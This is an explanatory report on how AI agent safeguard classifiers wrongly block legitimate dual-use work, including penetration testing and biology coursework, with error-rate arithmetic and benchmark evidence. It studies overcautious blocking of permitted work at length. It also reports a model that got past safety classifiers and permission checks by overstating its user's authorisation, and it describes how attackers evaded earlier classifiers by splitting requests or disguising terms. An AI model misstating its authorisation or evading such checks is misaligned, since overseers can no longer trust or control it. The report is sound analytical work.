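# False positives of agent action classifiers on legitimate dual-use work

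## How classifiers watch what an AI agent does

An action classifier is an automated system that checks an AI agent's requests, tool calls and outputs while the agent works and can block them. It is separate from the AI model it guards. AI developers run these classifiers to keep customers from using their models for computer intrusion, weapons work and other misuse. The classifiers also block lawful, useful work, because much skilled work is dual-use, meaning its methods can serve both legitimate and harmful ends.

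Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. A tester writes exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) much as a criminal would. A medicinal chemist predicts which candidate molecules are poisonous in order to discard them, but someone else could use the same predictions to find a poison. An economist can use a scraper, a program that collects web pages in bulk, to build a price series, and a fraudster can use one to find targets. Developers treat these fields differently. Anthropic's list of what the cybersecurity classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model cover includes exploit development among the things to block and leaves web scraping out of scope.

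### One step of an agent's work

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools such as a command line or a web browser, until it finishes a task, whereas an ordinary chatbot waits for a new message after each answer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are programming agents. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model behind Codex as one for long-running work that combines research, tool use and complex execution. By default, Codex runs its commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment without network access, but the user can widen its permissions.

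Suppose a penetration tester asks such an agent whether a client's web server has a known flaw. The request goes into the model's context, the text it works from. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, which is a structured instruction to run a command. Here, the command queries the server for its software version. The program around the model runs the command and adds the result to the context. The model then reasons again and issues the next call. A big job can take hundreds of these rounds, and much of what the agent has read (files, web pages, error messages) stays in the context.

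### Where the safeguards sit

Some of the protection is in the model itself, which developers train to decline clearly malicious requests. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* gives credential theft as an example. The model writes such refusals as ordinary text. A user of Antigravity, Google's agent tool, seems to have received one and reported it on Google's developer forum as *Agent subagent triggered false refusal for "vulnerability scanning"*. The user had asked the main agent to start a subagent, a helper that takes on part of a job, to check the user's own web code for bugs and security issues. The subagent quit at once, citing guidelines against vulnerability scanning on concrete targets.

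A classifier runs alongside the model and can act whether or not the model would refuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes its classifiers as smaller AI systems that act when someone asks for a potentially harmful task or when the model starts to produce harmful output. A classifier can also stop the model partway through a helpful answer.

Developers also review stored logs. This happens too late to stop a suspicious step, but it can find patterns that no single request reveals. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that span many requests and partly to find and reduce false positives. Its May 2025 safeguards plan already paired real-time classifiers with "more powerful offline classifiers" that search for jailbreaks, the prompting techniques that get past a model's safeguards.

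One layer's output can affect how another behaves. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was trained to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. The model can therefore refuse a question from one account that it would answer from another.

Claude Code's auto mode has a classifier that checks whether the agent is going beyond what its user authorised, for instance by deleting files nobody mentioned, rather than whether the customer is misusing the agent. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this classifier decides whether to allow risky tool calls before they run. It receives only the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic removes the model's prose, so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and tool results, which might contain hostile instructions.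 According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most paid plans from 14 August 2026. A penetration tester using Claude Code may therefore encounter two unrelated classifiers. The misuse classifier covers far more material, including files, search results and the agent's memory as well as the user's words.

### A flagged step, from score to block

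To build a misuse classifier, a developer first writes a list of content to block and allow (Anthropic calls this list a constitution). The developer then produces training examples from the list and trains the classifier on them. Anthropic repeated this process for Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026 to let more benign questions through.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) explains in detail how one such system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news article from August 2026, describes the same two-stage layout for cybersecurity on Claude Opus 5, so the penetration tester can serve as the example here too.

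As the model starts to write an exploit for the flaw the agent has found, a probe turns the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to each next word) into a suspicion score. The probe is little more than a weighted sum, and it adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the activations. The system averages the score over neighbouring words so that a single alarming term does not trigger it. If the average passes a set level, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a small language model that judges the output together with the conversation that led to it. The final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the second classifier. The system refuses if this score is above the threshold for intervening. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the complete system flagged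 0.05% of queries for refusal.

An earlier version of the system examined inputs and outputs separately. Attackers got around it by scattering a harmful question across the functions of a harmless-looking codebase, or by having the model call dangerous reagents "food flavorings". The newer design responds to these attacks by judging output in context, which closes much of that gap. Material from an hour ago therefore also affects how the system scores the current step, for a legitimate user as much as for an attacker. Because one flag blocks the rest of the response, Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe with a heavy penalty for confident alarms on harmless conversations.

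### What the user gets back

On its Fable models, Anthropic handles flagged requests mainly through fallback, which means passing them to a less capable model instead of refusing them. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that offensive cybersecurity requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, while biology and chemistry requests go to the newer Opus 5. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back, which may trigger the classifier again because the original request is still in the conversation. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. Some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, have no fallback. Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards and may block the requests it receives.

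Programs that call the model directly through Anthropic's API, the interface for outside software, have to opt into this. If they don't, a flagged request returns a normal response with the success code 200, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The response's stop reason is "refusal", and its content may be empty. An agent programmed to check only for error codes could treat the empty reply as a finished answer.

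When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as its first with High cybersecurity capability and used classifier-based monitors to look for signs of suspicious activity. The monitors rerouted high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in cybersecurity. At first the checks applied more to accounts than to single requests, but OpenAI said it planned to move to request-level checks in most cases. It told affected users to regain the stronger model through trusted access, a programme that loosens safeguards for people whose identity and work the company has checked. According to *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, rerouting began before the company had added notifications to tell users about it.

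For GPT-5.6, a later model, OpenAI replaced the automatic switch with a pause in the response while an additional check runs. The system then either lets the response continue or shows the message "This content can't be shown". The user can retry on a weaker model, and OpenAI promises that this control will not switch models silently.

A hard error leaves the user with less to work with. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) reproduces one from Claude Code. Helton, who writes about offensive security, had asked for interesting patterns in the new configuration options for git hooks, small scripts that run when a programmer saves or shares code. The agent returned an API error that cited Anthropic's usage policy and included instructions to edit the last message or start a new session, and to switch to an older model if the refusals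 continued.

The widest measure is a limit on the account. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer whose activity passes certain thresholds can lose access to the model for up to seven days, or until an appeal succeeds if that is sooner. During that time, requests fail with the error code "cyber_policy". If the customer's software attaches an identifier to each end user, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also reserves the right to warn, throttle, suspend or terminate, but states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

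### Counting the errors

A classifier's decision on a request has four possible outcomes. A true positive is a malicious request that gets blocked, and a false positive is a legitimate request that gets blocked. A true negative is a legitimate request that goes through, and a false negative is a malicious request that goes through. The numbers below are invented.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
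| Malicious requests | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Legitimate requests | 999 (false positives) | 98,901 (true negatives) | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that the classifier blocks, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Recall is the share of malicious requests that it blocks, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of blocked requests that are malicious, here 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%, so about eleven of every twelve blocks are mistaken even though the false-positive rate is only 1%.

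The cause is the base rate, the share of traffic that is malicious, which here is 0.1%. If 10% of the traffic were malicious and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, precision would rise to about 91%. Readers can't use a published error rate to calculate how many blocked users were innocent without an estimate of the base rate.

The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the classifier blocks. It is 1.1% in the table, and the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured is also a flag rate. The flag rate sets an upper limit on how many people a classifier inconveniences, but it counts attackers together with everyone else. It can also be low across all customers and still be very high among penetration testers. The same classifier will have a much lower rate per tool call than per session.

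### Why a block costs an agent more

A chat user can rephrase after a mistaken refusal, but an agent's errors accumulate over a long job. Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% for auto mode's complete pipeline on its employees' tool calls. If errors were independent, a job with 200 checked actions would have about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. Real errors cluster, so many jobs will have none and a job full of security material may have several.

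Auto mode is designed to let the agent continue after a false positive. A denial goes back to the agent as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to find a safer approach, so a false positive usually adds only one retry. Anthropic acknowledged that ending the session on every false positive would be a serious problem for long tasks. But after three denials in a row, or twenty in total, the system stops the agent and escalates to the human. If the agent is running unattended, the system terminates the process instead, and any larger program waiting for the result doesn't receive it.

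The misuse classifiers are more disruptive. When one of them interrupts a response and a fallback model takes over, only the text written so far passes to the new model. Anthropic instructs developers to drop the first model's reasoning and unfinished tool calls. For about an hour afterwards, requests in that conversation with fallback enabled normally go straight to the weaker fallback model, even for steps unrelated to the flagged one. After a series of requests that look risky, OpenAI may apply its additional checks to every request on the account, whatever its subject, so an agent that makes hundreds of calls may be delayed hundreds of times.

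Earlier material in a session can be enough to cause a block. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that security researchers using Claude Code could have a harmless follow-up message rejected because of something earlier in the conversation, and then had to start over. One of them, Tim Becker, got the same error on each of several exploit-development sessions he tried to resume. Content the user didn't type can also cause a block. At least one user found that Claude Code agents failed when they encountered security-related content in a codebase, and Anthropic's help pages list files, memory and search results as possible triggers.

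Finding out that a classifier was responsible can also take work. CloudThat, a cloud-computing firm, built Site Lens, an agent that assesses websites, to run on Fable 5. In testing, every scan switched to Opus 4.8 shortly after it began, with a warning that looked like a model availability problem. The team had to run reproducible tests and examine the session data to establish that the cybersecurity classifier had declined the request.

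## What counts as a false positive when the same action can attack or defend

Calculating a false-positive rate requires first deciding which requests were legitimate. That decision is hard for dual-use work, and developers also block some work they believe to be harmless. False positives come in three kinds.

### Errors, margins and rules

A classifier error is a block on content that the developer's rules allow and that nobody meant the classifier to catch. A margin block falls inside the safety margin, a band of probably benign requests that the developer blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. A policy block is a block that the rules require on a kind of task that some people do legitimately.

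Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 gives a clear example of a policy block. The model's classifiers block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled binaries (programs in the form a computer runs, without their source code). Anthropic considers this technique more common among attackers but acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to use it.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A developer can retrain a classifier to correct its errors, and can narrow the margin by raising the threshold. Neither change helps someone who has a good reason to look for flaws in binaries. A more accurate classifier would block that person more reliably, until Anthropic changed the rule or exempted the account.

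In principle, a developer can separate errors from margin blocks by scoring stored requests again without the margin, which removes the margin blocks and leaves the errors. Users can't run this test, and they get the same notice for both kinds of block.

Anthropic has not used the term "false positive" consistently. In June 2026 it said it had set Fable 5's classifiers to trigger on requests "that we know are likely benign", and it called the resulting blocks false positives although they were deliberate. In the September system card it defined false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which, read literally, excludes deliberate blocks.

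Published statistics often combine all three kinds. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that blocks fell by about 55% from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's early tests. That figure includes blocks that stopped attackers, so readers can't tell from it how far each kind fell. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation, so a tester who does little else may notice no improvement.

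The move from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 changed both the classifier's rules and its accuracy. Anthropic began to allow vulnerability searches in source code generally, and it reported fewer blocks on routine defensive work. To measure that drop, it sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and compared how many of them each classifier blocked. This is a reasonable way to count errors and margin blocks together. But an authorised penetration test isn't purely defensive, so the measure would probably miss blocks on it.

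Complaints also mix these kinds of block. In June 2026 SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security unit, who found that Fable 5 rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that a request to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. Anthropic means to allow secure coding, so Suiche had hit either an error or a margin block. A penetration tester who cannot get an exploit from the same model has hit a policy block, but would probably describe it in the same words.

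Even the remedy offered for a block may not fit its cause. Helton's question about git hooks looks like ordinary programming, so the block was probably a mistake. The error message nevertheless pointed to the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic's trusted-access programme for security work, which grants exemptions designed for policy blocks. A few days after registering, Helton had approval for "Dual-use cybersecurity activities".

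Such an approval affects whether a later block counts as a false positive. In a letter to a customer, Anthropic (2026) explained that a block may be a false positive if the activity falls within the dual-use scope of the customer's approval, but that ransomware development is ineligible whatever the customer's status. Blocking an exploit request therefore follows policy on an ordinary account but is a classifier error on an approved one. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* suggests that approved users who are still blocked check that they are using the organisation that holds the approval and that the activity is dual-use rather than prohibited.

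### Anthropic's four categories of cyber use

In July 2026 Anthropic published a detailed account of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. It sorts security work into four categories. The last column below, added for this report, applies the three kinds of block to a legitimate user's request in each category.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 | Kind of block |
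|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; tampering with logs; servers that control infected machines | Block all requests | Policy block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; exploit development; moving from one compromised machine to another | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors | Policy block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction | Margin block |
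| Benign use | Secure coding; log analysis; incident response | Allow | Classifier error or margin block |

The order reflects whether a technique helps attackers or defenders more. Anthropic prohibits techniques that help attackers far more than they help defenders. Security professionals use high-risk dual-use techniques in their daily work, and Anthropic judges their use by who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

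Defence evasion, which means hiding an intrusion from antivirus and monitoring software, is one technique that fits the scheme badly. Anthropic prohibits it because of its potential for harm and because it turns up so often in real attacks, but acknowledges that defenders use it regularly. A company that wants to know whether its monitoring would catch a skilled intruder has to let somebody try to slip past it. Anthropic may have softened its position since. Its *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, allows adversary emulation by vetted red teams, the groups that attack an organisation to test it. The page's examples of what remains off limits to everyone include denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data but not defence evasion, although the list isn't exhaustive.

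The July list of benign uses included malware reverse engineering (taking a malicious program apart to see how it works), but modifying or debugging malware was on the prohibited list. Analysts sometimes have to patch a sample before it will run in a laboratory, so a single job can involve both benign and prohibited uses. By October, Anthropic was warning that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis on generally available models, and it advised affected professionals to apply for verification. In July, such an interruption on Fable 5 would have been an error or a margin block, but verification is the remedy Anthropic uses for policy blocks.

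The July rule on finding vulnerabilities depended on facts outside the request. It treated a search as low-risk if other widely available models could find the same flaws, and high-risk if they could not. Neither the user nor the classifier can determine which sort of flaw a search will find until it is over, and the answer changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. The distinction between source code and binaries in Fable 5.1 is cruder, but a classifier can detect it.

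### The tester and the intruder

Suppose a company has hired a tester to probe its customer database. The tester's agent sends a command that exploits a known flaw and returns a list of user accounts. An hour later, an intruder's agent running on the same model sends the identical command to the same server and gets the same list. A classifier that receives only the command must give both actions the same score.

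This suggests a general argument:

1. Whether the command is legitimate depends on whether the server's owner authorised it.
2. Authorisation is not visible in the command.
3. A user's claim to have authorisation may be false.
4. Therefore a classifier cannot tell the tester from the intruder.

Authorisation does settle the matter in this example. Anthropic (2025) applied the same standard in its revised Usage Policy, which supports finding vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent. But legitimate work doesn't always need permission, since a malware analyst doesn't need the consent of the malware's author. Permission isn't always enough either, and Anthropic refuses ransomware development even to verified customers. Authorisation is also limited in scope, so a tester whose contract covers one server for two weeks isn't authorised to move on to the payroll system. And an exploit written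 for an authorised test may work just as well on somebody else's server a month later.

A single command doesn't show whether the work is authorised, but a developer can see much more than one command. An account with two years of test reports for named clients looks different from one opened yesterday. AppSec Santa (2026), an application-security newsletter, described a researcher who was blocked in the morning and approved about three hours later. From the early approvals, the newsletter concluded that approval depended on public work tied to an organisation, such as published write-ups, conference talks and credited discoveries of vulnerabilities. This evidence is about the person and reveals little about the target. A newly qualified tester has hardly any of it, and a thief who takes over an established account benefits from the owner's record.

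Ownership of the target can also help distinguish defense from attack. A company could prove that it controls a web domain by adding a code to the domain's public records. This would work for a company that tests its own systems, but a hired tester would separately need the owner's consent. In Fable 5.1, Anthropic uses access to source code as a rougher sign of ownership, because defenders usually have the source code of what they protect, whereas attackers often have only the compiled program. But attackers can also download open-source code, and a tester who examines a commercial product may receive only the binary.

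The rest of the session may contain stronger evidence. The tester's agent may have read a document that sets out the scope of the test, and will probably write up its findings and stop. The intruder's agent is more likely to copy the data out and delete the logs. But the revealing steps often come after the command the classifier has to judge, and an intruder can paste in a forged scope document.

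Claims of authorisation are easy to fake, and the model is not a reliable check on them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. The false claim may also come from the model. In rare cases during Anthropic's internal use, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what its user had authorised.

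Evidence that an intruder could fake is still useful if faking it is difficult. Suppose that one in ten people who send the command is an intruder (all the numbers here are invented). If 95% of testers and 90% of intruders type that they have permission, intruders still make up 9.5% of those who make the claim, so the developer learns almost nothing from it. Now suppose the developer asks for documents it can check, which 80% of testers but only 2% of intruders can supply. The share of intruders falls to about 0.3% among people who supply the documents and rises to 35% among those who don't, a group that includes a fifth of the testers.

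So the argument holds for a classifier that sees only the command, or the command and the user's explanation, but not for a system that can check facts about the account and the target. Such a system will still treat some honest people worse because they lack paperwork. Consistent with this, Anthropic blocks high-risk work by default and asks for evidence from outside the conversation. For example, an in-house red team that applies for looser limits must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A stated purpose can still count against a user, since Anthropic prohibits any request with stated malicious intent at every level of access.

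### Judging the content instead of the intent

A developer can also judge a request by what a full answer would contribute to attack and to defence, rather than try to infer intent. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose this in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. Most of them work at Irregular, an AI security company.

One of their examples is a request to use supplied Amazon cloud credentials to search all storage for files with "password", "credential" or "key" in their names, download those files, and then clear the last 24 hours of access logs. Three leading models refused this request when it came with an openly malicious preamble but complied when the preamble was left out, although the requested actions were identical. An attacker could therefore get these models to comply by not stating the malicious intent.

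To build the framework, security experts wrote requests ranging from benign to malicious and rated them while ignoring stated intent. They then looked for pairs of requests with identical ratings that a sensible policy might treat differently, and added or sharpened dimensions until they found no more obvious pairs, ending with five dimensions.

| Dimension | What it measures | Rating of the credentials request |
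|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Meaningful: it performs core steps of the theft |
| Offensive risk | Expected harm if the user is an attacker | Medium: stolen secrets could open further systems |
| Technical complexity | The expertise that the answer would demonstrate | Low to moderate: mostly standard cloud operations |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Limited without further context |
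| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders make such requests | Low: defenders rarely combine so broad a search with clearing logs |

The scale for offensive contribution shows how a task can gradually become more dangerous. Checking a private codebase for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and checking it for common security flaws contributes a little. Writing exploits for those flaws is a meaningful contribution. If the agent also finds targets on the internet and runs the exploits against them, it has automated most of the attack.

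Contribution and complexity indicate how much the answer would raise an attacker's chance of success, which a developer can weigh against the harm a successful attack would cause. Defensive benefit and frequency indicate the value to defenders across all users. The developer then writes a rule that combines the ratings. The strictest of the three example policies allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, so it refuses the credentials request. It also refuses a request to review a company's domain-name settings and suggest more secure ones, which the experts rated as medium risk even though it contributes almost nothing to an attack. The two looser policies allow that review, but only the loosest allows a request to switch off monitoring alerts for one range of addresses. Linder and colleagues recommend none of the three and say the strictest would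 block many useful defensive requests.

This approach separates some requests that a list of topics would treat alike. Linder and colleagues compare two requests for ways to make a program start automatically, one on Windows and the other on a Cisco Meraki network device. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, puts both under the same heading. The experts rated the Windows request as low risk, simple and quite common among legitimate users, and the Cisco request as medium risk, expert-level and quite uncommon. A policy could therefore allow the first and refuse the second, which would avoid blocking many system administrators.

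The rule always gives the tester and the intruder the same answer because their requests have the same content. If it refuses both, the tester has met a policy block, though one whose reasons the developer can state and revise. The frequency dimension also reintroduces a little guesswork about intent, because Linder and colleagues treat rare requests as a weak sign of malice, while acknowledging that much legitimate work is rare too. Treating rarity this way would mostly hurt specialists.

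The framework also has practical limits. People produced the ratings, and a deployed system would need to produce them automatically. The experts disagreed about some ratings, such as how much skill it takes to extract data from the file where Windows servers store scrambled account passwords. They found the frequency ratings especially subjective and suggested replacing them with collected data. The example policies illustrate how the framework works, but they come without measured error rates on real traffic, so nobody can yet say whether it would produce fewer false positives than Anthropic's categories at the same level of protection.

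The framework also rates each request separately, so an attacker can split an operation into steps that each look minor. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an espionage campaign run largely through AI that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as an example of this. They recommend adding controls that track a user's requests over time. Those controls would catch more attacks split this way, but a genuine penetration test is also a long series of small steps towards a break-in, so distinguishing the two would require other evidence.

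## How often legitimate work is blocked

When malicious sessions are ten times rarer than in the earlier example, almost every blocked session is legitimate. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier blocks 95% of malicious sessions and 1% of legitimate ones (these numbers are also invented). Out of a million sessions, it blocks 95 of the 100 malicious ones and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than one in a hundred blocked sessions is malicious.

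Raising recall would barely change this, since perfect recall would add only five true alarms. Lowering the false-positive rate would help far more. For half of all blocks to be correct, the developer would have to cut that rate to roughly the recall multiplied by the base rate, which here is 0.0095%, or one legitimate session in about 10,500.

The arithmetic also helps with reading published figures, many of which are flag rates. If *p* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then:

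flag rate = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

With the numbers above, the flag rate is 1.009%, almost the same as the false-positive rate of 1%. So if attackers are rare, the flag rate is a good estimate of how often legitimate users get blocked, provided that margin blocks and policy blocks also count as false positives. If attackers are common, the estimate is too high.

A false-positive rate of 1% is realistic for some systems. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique that Anthropic has used since June. After each response, the model receives a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety and replies with a label, a priority for human review and a one-sentence reason. On Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, this flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority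 ones. These rates treat the stronger classifier's verdicts as correct, so they don't account for its mistakes. Because the assessment comes after the response, a false alarm doesn't interrupt anyone's work, so a 1% false-positive rate is much less disruptive here than it would be for a classifier that blocks conversations.

### What a percentage counts

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic said that the model's safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. This flag rate includes blocks that Anthropic intended. In a billing guide for developers, Anthropic described the launch arrangement as fallback "on every topic related to biology and cybersecurity". Many of the blocks were therefore margin blocks or policy blocks, and the figure doesn't show how many were classifier errors.

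The average block rate also includes people who never work in a sensitive field. Suppose 4% of sessions concern biology or cybersecurity and the classifier blocks all of them. The overall rate is 4%, the same as if the classifier had blocked 4% of sessions at random. Random blocking would occasionally inconvenience everyone, but blocking these fields leaves most customers unaffected while biologists can't use the model for their work.

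Vals AI, a company that tests language models, found that Fable 5 at launch refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

Estimates for other safeguards use different denominators. In June 2026, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted an Anthropic estimate that safeguards aimed at AI development work would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguards would have affected about 30% of their traffic. If they sent ten times the average, the share would have been about 3%. Anthropic soon retreated from the policy, which had included silent interventions, after researchers objected.

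Even a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on each tool call adds up over a long agent job. If the calls were independent, a job with 200 of them would have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of at least one false alarm.

False alarms within a job are probably not independent, because exploit code early in a job can raise the score of every later call. Suppose that 1% of 200-call jobs carry a 10% risk of a false alarm on every call and the rest carry none. The average is still 0.1% per call, but only about 1% of jobs have a false alarm, and each of those has about 20 if it continues after the first. An average of 0.1% per call could therefore affect anywhere from 0.1% to 20% of 200-call jobs, depending on how strongly the false alarms cluster.

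A per-session rate, such as Anthropic's 5%, already includes this accumulation. But it averages over both short chats and jobs that run for hours, so it probably understates the risk for a long agent job on the same subject.

### Exam questions that set off the classifier

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an independent probe from June 2026, avoided the base-rate problem by sending only harmless questions. The 120 questions were the first 15 test questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used set of academic multiple-choice questions.

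Three of the subjects were far from any policy concern. Another three were ordinary coursework close to biology and chemistry, and the last two, virology and computer security, were fields the classifiers were meant to monitor. Each question included an instruction to reply with only the letter of the answer and ran in a fresh Claude Code process, so no earlier conversation could affect the result. A script sorted the outcomes into answers and usage-policy errors. As a control, Claude Opus 4.8 received the same questions in the same way.

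| Subject | Why the probe included it | Blocked on Fable 5 | Blocked on Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | No policy concern | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | No policy concern | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | No policy concern | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| High-school biology | Coursework near a sensitive field | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College chemistry | Coursework near a sensitive field | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
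| College medicine | Coursework near a sensitive field | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Virology | Expected to trigger the classifier | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | Expected to trigger the classifier | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Total | | 43 of 120 (36%) | 0 of 120 |

The blocked questions included ones on natural selection in giraffes, how many phases a three-component mixture can have at equilibrium, and how long muscles take to rebuild phosphocreatine after hard exercise. Opus 4.8 answered every question in the same test program, so the blocks came from the safeguards around Fable 5. Each block returned a hard error instead of an answer from a fallback model. According to the probe's write-up, one such error in a subagent can halt the session that started it.

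Anthropic later confirmed that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, although the write-up describes the results as a misfire. Most of the biology blocks were therefore margin blocks, and the classifier was doing roughly what Anthropic wanted. The blocks still hindered users such as biology teachers, but the 36% is a poor measure of how often the classifier made mistakes.

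The overall rate also depends on the choice of subjects. The rate was zero for the three that were far from any concern, and without them the overall rate would be 57%.

With 15 questions per subject, the rate for each subject is imprecise. If the chemistry questions were a random sample, 9 blocks out of 15 would be consistent with a true rate between about 32% and 84%. The classifier blocked high-school biology more often than virology, which the write-up emphasizes, but a gap that large would occur about one time in ten if questions in both subjects were equally likely to be blocked. The classifier blocked no computer security questions, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 18%.

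Exam questions are also a poor stand-in for agent work. None of the computer-security questions involved running a command or reading someone's code. SC Media reported in the same month that security researchers had described being blocked on routine tasks, so the probe probably understates how often legitimate security work is blocked.

It also captures only one configuration on one date. Anthropic can change the classifier on its servers without changing the model. It did so in August and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks, so the biology results above no longer describe what users get.

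### Points lost on benchmarks

Benchmarks offer larger samples, and many include agent tasks. Except in benchmarks that test hacking skill, nearly everything is legitimate, so almost any block is a false positive in the broad sense. But the mix of subjects differs from that of ordinary traffic, and benchmarks tend to contain a lot of difficult science.

Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, ran Fable 5 on its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5 on roughly 8% of the tasks, most of them science questions. Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many fields.

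The rate was far higher on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long agent tasks with checkable results. The safeguards intervened on about 35% of its tasks, often partway through. Longer tasks give a classifier more chances to fire, but the benchmark's mix of subjects is also different, so length may explain only part of the difference in rates.

ProgramBench was the extreme case. It gives an agent a compiled program and its documentation and asks for new source code that behaves the same way. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a 100% fallback rate for Fable 5 on it, and thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, also noted that the classifiers blocked its tasks. The benchmark forbids decompiling, but working from a binary without its source probably looks like reverse engineering. The same blog post suggested publishing a "hit safeguard %" beside every benchmark score, which would make such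 cases easy to spot.

The harm from a block is the difference between what the stronger model would have achieved and what the user gets instead. Vals AI's two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, show how much the replacement matters. When Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, the combined score was 93.18%, second among the models Vals AI had tested. When every refusal counted as a failure, the score was 55.56%, which ranked 94th.

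The 37.6-point gap consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the safeguards must have blocked at least that share of the test. A developer without fallback would have received no answer to those questions. With fallback, the loss on questions of this kind was small, because Opus 4.8 could answer most of them. Fallback made little difference on Vals AI's overall index, which covers economically useful tasks in general. The score was 75.14% with fallback and 74.92% without.

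Opus 4.8, the fallback model, is a weaker substitute for Fable 5 on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. When the safeguards handed tasks over to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. Those tasks may have been harder, so the difference between 22.8% and 17.6% isn't a reliable estimate of how much the handover lowered the pass rate.

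The cleanest comparison is between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic tested both on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks in areas such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proofs. Mythos 5.1 averaged 60.9% over 660 trials, and Fable 5.1 averaged 55.8% over 990.

paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, cites a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap of 5.1 points to cybersecurity safeguards firing on tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. On the classification used earlier, these would be classifier errors or margin blocks.

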